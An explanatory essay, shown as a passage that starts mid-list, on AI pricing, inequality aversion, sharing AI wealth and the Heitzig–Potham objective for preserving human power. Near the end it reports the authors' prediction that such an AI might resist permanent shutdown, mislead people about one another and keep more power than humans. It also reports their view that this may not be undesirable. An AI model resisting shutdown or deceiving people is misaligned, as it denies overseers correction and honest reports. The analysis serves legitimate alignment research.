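
1. its profits
2. the welfare of households, with more weight on poorer ones
3. the wages of workers whose pay AI pushes down, measured as a share of what they earned before.

A firm that cares only about profit follows Lerner's rule, (P − MC)/P = 1/e. P is the price, MC is the cost of supplying one more unit, and e is the elasticity of demand, or how strongly customers cut back when the price rises. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a number M that reflects the firm's other aims:

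(P − MC)/P = M/e

M = 1 − μ + (μg + λs) × n/q

μ is the average weight on households' welfare, and a higher μ pushes the price down toward cost because cheap AI benefits customers. The term g is the extra weight on workers in the job, relative to the average household, so it is positive if they are poor and negative if they are rich. λ is the weight on avoiding disruption, and s is larger when the workers' wages are low. The ratio n/q is the amount of work people do in the job divided by the amount AI does. As AI takes over more of the job, n/q shrinks, and the concerns about distribution and disruption fade.

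Lehr and Restrepo apply the formula to 525 US occupations, one at a time, and assume that AI can do each job at half the cost of human labor. They set μ at 0.5, so the firm will give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for households. They take the weights on rich and poor households from earlier research that inferred them from the US tax system. The resulting markups over cost are:

| What the firm values | Initial markup, low-paid jobs | Initial markup, high-paid jobs | Markup in the long run |
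|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 32% | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and efficiency | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Profit, efficiency and distribution | 15.1% | 14% | 20% |
| All of these and avoiding disruption | 33% | 15% | 20% |

Caring about efficiency halves the markup, while caring about who gains changes it by a tenth of a point for low-paid jobs and about one point for high-paid jobs. One reason is that AI soon does about four times as much work in each job as people did before, so the benefits of a lower price are large compared with the lost wages.

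The other reason is that low-paid workers often don't live in poor households. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid 5 percent of occupations, but their households are on average at the 42nd percentile of income, because many cashiers live with people who earn more. Economists, by contrast, are on average at the 90th percentile. Many of the poorest households have no wages for AI to reduce. An extra dollar for workers in the lowest-paid jobs brings a distributional benefit of only about 1 cent, while a dollar for those in the highest-paid jobs carries a penalty of 12 cents.

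Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a powerful AI firm does the most good by charging less than it could, except perhaps at the very start. They also argue against taxing AI to protect workers, because a monopolist's high prices already slow AI's spread. An AI company might welcome the advice about taxes, but following the advice about prices would cost it money. The case is weaker if several AI firms compete, because prices are then already close to cost, and distribution and disruption become the main reasons to change them.

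The finding that distribution hardly matters also depends on weights that favor the bottom group only slightly. The firm would give up $1 of profit to raise incomes by $1.90 at the bottom or by $3 at the top, so a dollar at the bottom counts about 1.6 times as much as one at the top. If the top group has ten times the income of the bottom group, these weights imply an ε of about 0.2.

To test stronger preferences, Lehr and Restrepo multiply each household's difference from the average weight by ten. The markup on AI that replaces low-paid workers rises by only one percentage point, while the markup on AI that replaces the highest-paid workers falls to half of what a firm concerned only with profit and efficiency would charge. But these weights don't match a high ε. A dollar at the bottom of the income distribution counts only about 1.5 times as much as the average dollar. At the very top,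 the weight becomes negative, so the firm would treat a rich person's gain as a harm, which no value of ε implies. The mix of incomes in cashiers' households would matter at any ε, but the test doesn't show what a firm with ε = 1 or 2 would do.

The model also leaves out much of what people fear about AI. It covers only the United States, so a call-center worker in Manila who loses a job to an American AI system has no weight. It assumes that AI automates one occupation at a time and that 4 percent of the affected workers can move to other work each year. Moving would be harder if AI were taking many jobs at once. When Lehr and Restrepo ask what a government planner would do, they give the AI firm's owners the same weight as the average household, but a judge with a positive ε would give them less if they were richer than average.

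### Whether ε should stay the same as people get richer

Atkinson's formula applies the same ε to a poor society and to one that AI has made a hundred times richer. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) question this with an example. A judge might choose incomes of $50,000 each for two people over $95,000 for one and $25,000 for the other, because $25,000 is close to poverty. The same judge might choose $190,000 for one and $50,000 for the other over $100,000 each, because nobody is poor in either case. The incomes in the second choice are double those in the first, so no constant ε allows both preferences.

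Echenique and colleagues let aversion to inequality depend on how well off society is overall. The level of welfare determines how much extra weight the worst-off get, but it also depends on that weight, so they look for a level consistent with the weight it implies. In one version, the judge cares only about the worst-off person until that person passes a threshold, and only about the average after that.

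With a threshold of 8, this judge would rank the concentrated future first, the shared future second, no AI third and the displacement future last. Many people might agree that it is acceptable for an AI owner to become very rich as long as nobody falls into poverty. Yet no constant ε can produce this ranking, because preferring the concentrated future to the shared one requires an ε below about 0.95, while preferring no AI to the displacement future requires one above about 1.1.

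The drawback is that the judgment depends so heavily on the threshold. If it were 15 instead of 8, the concentrated future would be no better than having no AI, because the poorest person would still have only 10. Changing the weights gradually would avoid this sharp jump, but someone would still have to decide how fast they should change.

It is also not obvious that aversion should fall as welfare rises. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but in a disaster they try to save as many lives as possible, even if the sickest die. Echenique and colleagues show that their method can represent aversion that either rises or falls with welfare. They also cite Costa-Font and Cowell's finding that people's aversion to inequality falls as income rises. This supports the idea that aversion should fall, but how individuals feel at different incomes is not the same as how a society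 should judge itself as it grows richer.

If money buys only comfort, a rich society can reasonably use a lower ε because everyone already has enough. That reasoning is weaker if money also buys control over other people, since AI could make the gap in control largest when everyone is comfortable.

### Whether the owners will keep sharing

Income may be the wrong thing to measure if the people who control AI can later refuse to share what they earn from it. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, argue that by the time a basic income or the Windfall Clause is needed, AI's owners may be powerful enough to avoid paying and other citizens too weak to make them. They favor "predistribution," giving people skills, computing power and shares in AI before wealth becomes concentrated. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* likewise objects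 that the Clause takes effect only after AI has made a few owners extremely rich.

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank plans for sharing AI's income by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces it. Charity from the owners gives the least. A basic income gives a little more, because citizens can vote for the government that collects the taxes. A sovereign wealth fund also makes the state a shareholder, and universal basic capital gives citizens shares of their own. Citizens would have the most control if they had "kill switches" that could shut down their own machines, much as workers today can go on strike.

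The argument for more control is that democracy and the welfare state grew up when elites needed workers, who could organize and refuse to work. If AI does the work, workers lose that leverage. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since nearly every developed country already spends heavily on people whose labor the market values little, such as the elderly and the disabled. But these payments have survived in countries where most adults still work and pay taxes, so they are limited evidence about a country where almost nobody does.

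How much this risk matters also depends on ε. Suppose a tax in the concentrated future takes 120 from the owner and gives 60 to each of the others, so that incomes become 70, 100 and 130. Suppose also that spreading ownership of the AI would cost a fifth of total income and leave people with 60, 80 and 100. Everyone is better off with the tax than with shared ownership as long as the owner keeps paying. If the owner stops, incomes go back to 10, 40 and 250. A judge who weights each outcome by its probability would choose shared ownership if the chance of the owner stopping were above 69 percent at ε = 0.5, 29 percent at ε = 1 or 7 percent at ε = 2.

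Shared ownership is not completely safe either, because shares are worth something only while courts and governments enforce the owners' rights. If the tax and shared ownership produced identical incomes this year, the Atkinson index would be the same for both, even though one person might be able to end the payments under the tax. Counting that difference directly would require measuring people's power as well as their incomes.

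## Weighing one person's power against another's

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a direct measure of people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of goals, and an AI whose only aim is to increase it. The AI would try to keep people able to pursue whatever they might come to want, without trying to guess what they actually want.

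Such an AI often has to choose whose power to increase, so it needs a rule for weighing one person's power against another's. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a version of Atkinson's rule from axioms.

### From possible goals to an action

The AI starts with a model of the world, which includes how people would behave if they had various goals. It then works through six steps:

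1. For each goal that a person might have, it estimates the chance that the person would attain the goal if they tried, with a discount for goals that take longer.
2. It raises each chance to a power ζ (zeta) and adds up the results, which gives the effective number of goals the person can attain. The base-2 logarithm of this number is the person's individual power I, in bits.
3. It combines everyone's power at one moment into a single number, P.
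4. It combines P over all future moments, with less weight on later ones and a preference for steady power over power that rises and falls.
5. It combines the possible futures, with a penalty for uncertainty.
6. It chooses an action by soft maximization, which means that better-scoring actions are more likely but the top-scoring one is not certain.

Someone who is certain to attain whichever of two goals they choose has 1 bit of power, and someone who can do the same with 16 goals has 4 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ at 2, which favors reliability. A person with a 50 percent chance of attaining each of four goals then has an effective number of goals of 4 × 0.5² = 1, or 0 bits of power.

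Empowerment, an older measure, counts how much a person's actions could influence the world, whether or not anyone cares about the result. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example of how it can go wrong. An AI can either let a person flip seven switches that have nothing to do with their goals, or let them attain any one of four goals. Over three steps, the switches score 9 bits of empowerment and the help with goals scores 3.7. Heitzig and Potham's measure counts four attainable goals when the AI helps with goals and none when it offers the switches.

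The AI weights people's power in each possible future and then averages over futures. It therefore weights outcomes rather than prospects, although each person's power itself depends on probabilities. It also compares people moment by moment, so two people who take turns being powerful count as unequal the whole time. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that works out each person's lifetime power before comparing people, but say they chose to compare people at each moment first mostly for pragmatic reasons.

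### The axioms behind P

The formula for combining people's power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum covers everyone, and ξ (xi) is the degree of power-inequality aversion. People with little power contribute the largest terms. Because of the minus sign, P rises as the sum shrinks. These are the main axioms that lead to the formula:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which person has which level of power |
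| Independence | People whose power is the same in two situations do not affect how the situations rank |
| Delay invariance | Reducing everyone's chances by the same factor does not change the ranking |
| Pigou–Dalton over bits | Moving bits from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement |
| Limited trade-off | For some losses to one person, no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up |
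| Disempowerment focus | Adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged |

Independence means that the AI must give each person's power a value and add up the values. Delay invariance then requires that value to grow exponentially with the person's bits, grow in proportion to them, or level off toward a maximum. Pigou–Dalton over bits rules out the first two, because an extra bit has to be worth less to someone who already has more. Limited trade-off also rules them out, because without a maximum, a large enough gain could make up for any loss.

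Heitzig and Potham assume one of these two axioms as well as disempowerment focus, but disempowerment focus alone is enough, because only the third kind of function lets a person's term shrink to zero as their power grows. Someone who wants a different formula therefore has to reject either all three of these axioms or one of the others.

### The same rule in Atkinson's terms

Neither paper cites Atkinson. Heitzig and Potham do point out that constant absolute aversion to inequality in bits is the same as constant relative aversion to inequality in the number of attainable goals, and the rest of the connection takes only a few lines. Let X = 2^I be the number of goals a person can attain. Then 2^(−ξI) is X^(−ξ), and P contains the same sum as Atkinson's EDE with the power 1 − ε equal to −ξ:

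EDE = [(1/n) Σ X^(−ξ)]^(−1/ξ), with ε = 1 + ξ

P = ξ log₂(EDE) − log₂(n)

For a fixed number of people n, P rises exactly when the EDE rises. The logarithm of this EDE is the Kolm–Pollak EDE of people's bits, with κ = ξ ln 2.

In 2025 Heitzig and Potham set ξ at 1, which means ε = 2. Suppose three people can attain 2, 4 and 16 goals:

| Change | Attainable goals | EDE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 16 | 3.69 |
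| The most powerful person's number doubles | 2, 4, 32 | 3.84 |
| The least powerful person's number doubles | 4, 4, 16 | 5.33 |
| One bit moves from the most to the least powerful | 4, 4, 8 | 4.80 |

Both doublings add one bit, but the one at the bottom raises the EDE about eleven times as much. No gain to the most powerful person could raise the EDE above 4.

The last row shows why Pigou–Dalton over bits requires an ε above 1. Moving a bit halves one person's number of goals and doubles the other's, so the total falls from 22 to 16. At ε = 0.5, the transfer lowers the EDE from 6.1 to 5.2. At ε = 1 it leaves the EDE unchanged, and only above 1 does it raise the EDE. If the axiom applied to numbers of goals instead of bits, any positive ε would satisfy it. Much of the aversion to inequality in P therefore comes from measuring power on a logarithmic scale.

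### Whether a last choice is safe

Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 because it discourages the AI from "taking away a person's last binary choice." If two people have 1 bit each, each contributes 0.5 to the sum. Cutting one person to 0 bits raises their term to 1, but the other person's term can't fall by more than 0.5, so no gain to the other person can make up for the loss.

The protection gets weaker with more people. The 2026 paper proves that gains to k other people who start at 1 bit cannot offset the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. At ξ = 1, this guarantee holds for only one other person. Three people with 1 bit each have a sum of 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits, the sum falls to 1.25 and P goes up. P would go up as long as both ended above 2 bits.

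A higher ξ protects against larger groups. At ξ = 10 the guarantee covers 1,023 other people, and covering eight billion takes a ξ of about 33. But at that value, raising one person from two attainable goals to four would outweigh any gain to eight billion people who already have four.

The guarantee describes the worst case, in which everyone else also has only 1 bit. More powerful people have less to add to P. At ξ = 1, it would take more than 512 people with 10 bits each to offset the loss of someone's last bit, and even eight billion people with 34 bits each could not offset it. The safety of a person's last choice at ξ = 1 therefore depends on how many goals the AI thinks ordinary people can attain.

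Heitzig and Potham concede that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme. They defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that everyone should have some choices that are theirs to make, whatever others would gain. But such a right must hold however many people would benefit from overriding it, and no finite ξ guarantees that for every population size.

The formula also doesn't treat the last choice as special. Suppose everyone has 1,024 attainable goals and one person drops to 512. That person has the same protection against gains to others as they would if everyone had two goals and they dropped to one. A rule that no one may fall below 1 bit would be closer to a right. Heitzig and Potham consider using power as a constraint on an AI that pursues some other aim, but their constraint applies to the total across all people, so it wouldn't protect each person either.

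### The evidence so far

In one of the simple situations Heitzig and Potham worked out, their AI has to divide a resource between two people. It splits the resource equally as long as each extra unit gives a person no more additional bits than the one before.

The exception is a resource that becomes much more useful the more of it one person has. Suppose a share m of the resource gives a person m² bits. Splitting it equally between two people gives each a quarter of a bit, while giving everything to one person gives that person 1 bit and the other none. At ξ = 1 the AI does best by giving everything to one person, and the equal split becomes better only when ξ is above about 3.5. Votes in a company might work like this, because a majority can decide everything.

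Heitzig and Potham also trained an AI in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of squares. A locked door stood between a simulated person and the square they wanted to reach. The AI did not know which square that was and got no reward for helping the person reach it. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is a good sign that an AI can help people without knowing their goals, but the experiment did not test how the AI would weigh one person's power against another's, because the environment contained only one person.

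In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained AI assistants to increase one user's influence over gridworlds shared with a bystander. The bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 percent of these gridworlds, depending on the setup. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, which is a reason to include everyone in the objective, as P does. But Yang and colleagues used a version of the older empowerment measure and did not test P or any other way of combining people's power.

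Heitzig and Potham promised a companion paper with tests of the approach and methods for larger environments. The November 2026 follow-up by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues is mainly theoretical and limited to the case of one person, and they do not claim that the power measure is a safe objective by itself. The case for P's way of weighting people still rests on the axioms and small worked examples.

### How to count goals

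A person's measured power depends on how finely the AI divides up their possible goals. In the example with 2, 4 and 16 attainable goals, suppose the AI's model splits each of the least powerful person's two goals into eight variants. That person now counts as having 16 goals, so the AI would prioritize the person with four, although nothing in the world has changed. Splitting everyone's goals in the same proportion would not change the ranking.

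Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this makes the measure open to mistakes and manipulation. As one remedy, they suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. The count then depends on how detailed the model of the world is, which they name as another thing that could go wrong. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a separate manuscript on how an AI with this kind of objective can game the choice of goals.

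### Power over other people

An owner who could cut off everyone else's income has power over them even without using it. P reflects this power only to the extent that the AI expects the owner to use it, because the AI estimates people's chances from how it thinks others will behave. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to be reluctant to give people the means to harm others, but they did not analyze this formally. They leave the study of people's ability to affect one another's power to future research.

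The same problem arises when people depend on the AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) defines a person's power as what they could still secure no matter what an AI adviser told them. Someone who gets used to following an assistant's driving directions without checking them still arrives, so their power can stay high by Heitzig and Potham's measure. It falls by Oberman's measure, because bad directions could now take them to the wrong place.

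Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might break down or turn against people at some point. It would then have a reason not to let people rely on it too much. The strength of that reason would depend on the probability the designers assigned to such a failure.

### The AI's own power

P adds up only human power, so no value of ξ limits the gap between people and the AI. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with a series of boxes full of switches that each control some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The AI hands those over and keeps the rest, so it ends up with more power than the people it is helping. It keeps the rest because handing over switches that people can't use would only delay opening the next box.

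Heitzig and Potham also predict that the AI might resist being permanently shut down, and that it might mislead people about one another if that would help them cooperate. They reply that the AI would do these things only when doing so increased total human power, so it is not clear that the behavior is undesirable. That reply holds only if their measure captures everything important about power. They chose soft maximization partly because they doubt that it does, and they call for independent researchers to look for failures.

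### Population size

Because of the term −log₂(n) in the formula for P, doubling the population lowers P by 1 bit if the distribution of power stays the same. At ξ = 1, everyone's number of attainable goals would have to double to offset this. Adding a fourth person with 16 attainable goals to the group with 2, 4 and 16 lowers P from 0.30 to 0.19, even though nobody loses anything. This follows from disempowerment focus, because if a new person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged, anyone with less must lower it.

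An AI that maximized P might therefore have a reason to discourage births. The effect of a death on P depends on whether the sum still includes the dead. If they count as having 0 bits, a death lowers P or leaves it unchanged, but if the sum covers only the living, every death raises P, other things being equal. Heitzig and Potham say only that problems of population ethics are likely to arise in very large settings, as they do in welfare theory.

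Using the EDE instead of P would remove the penalty for having more people, but it would give up disempowerment focus. A new person would raise the score if they had more power than the EDE and lower it if they had less. The score would also rise if the least powerful person disappeared. In the example, removing the person who can attain only two goals raises the EDE from 3.69 to 6.4.
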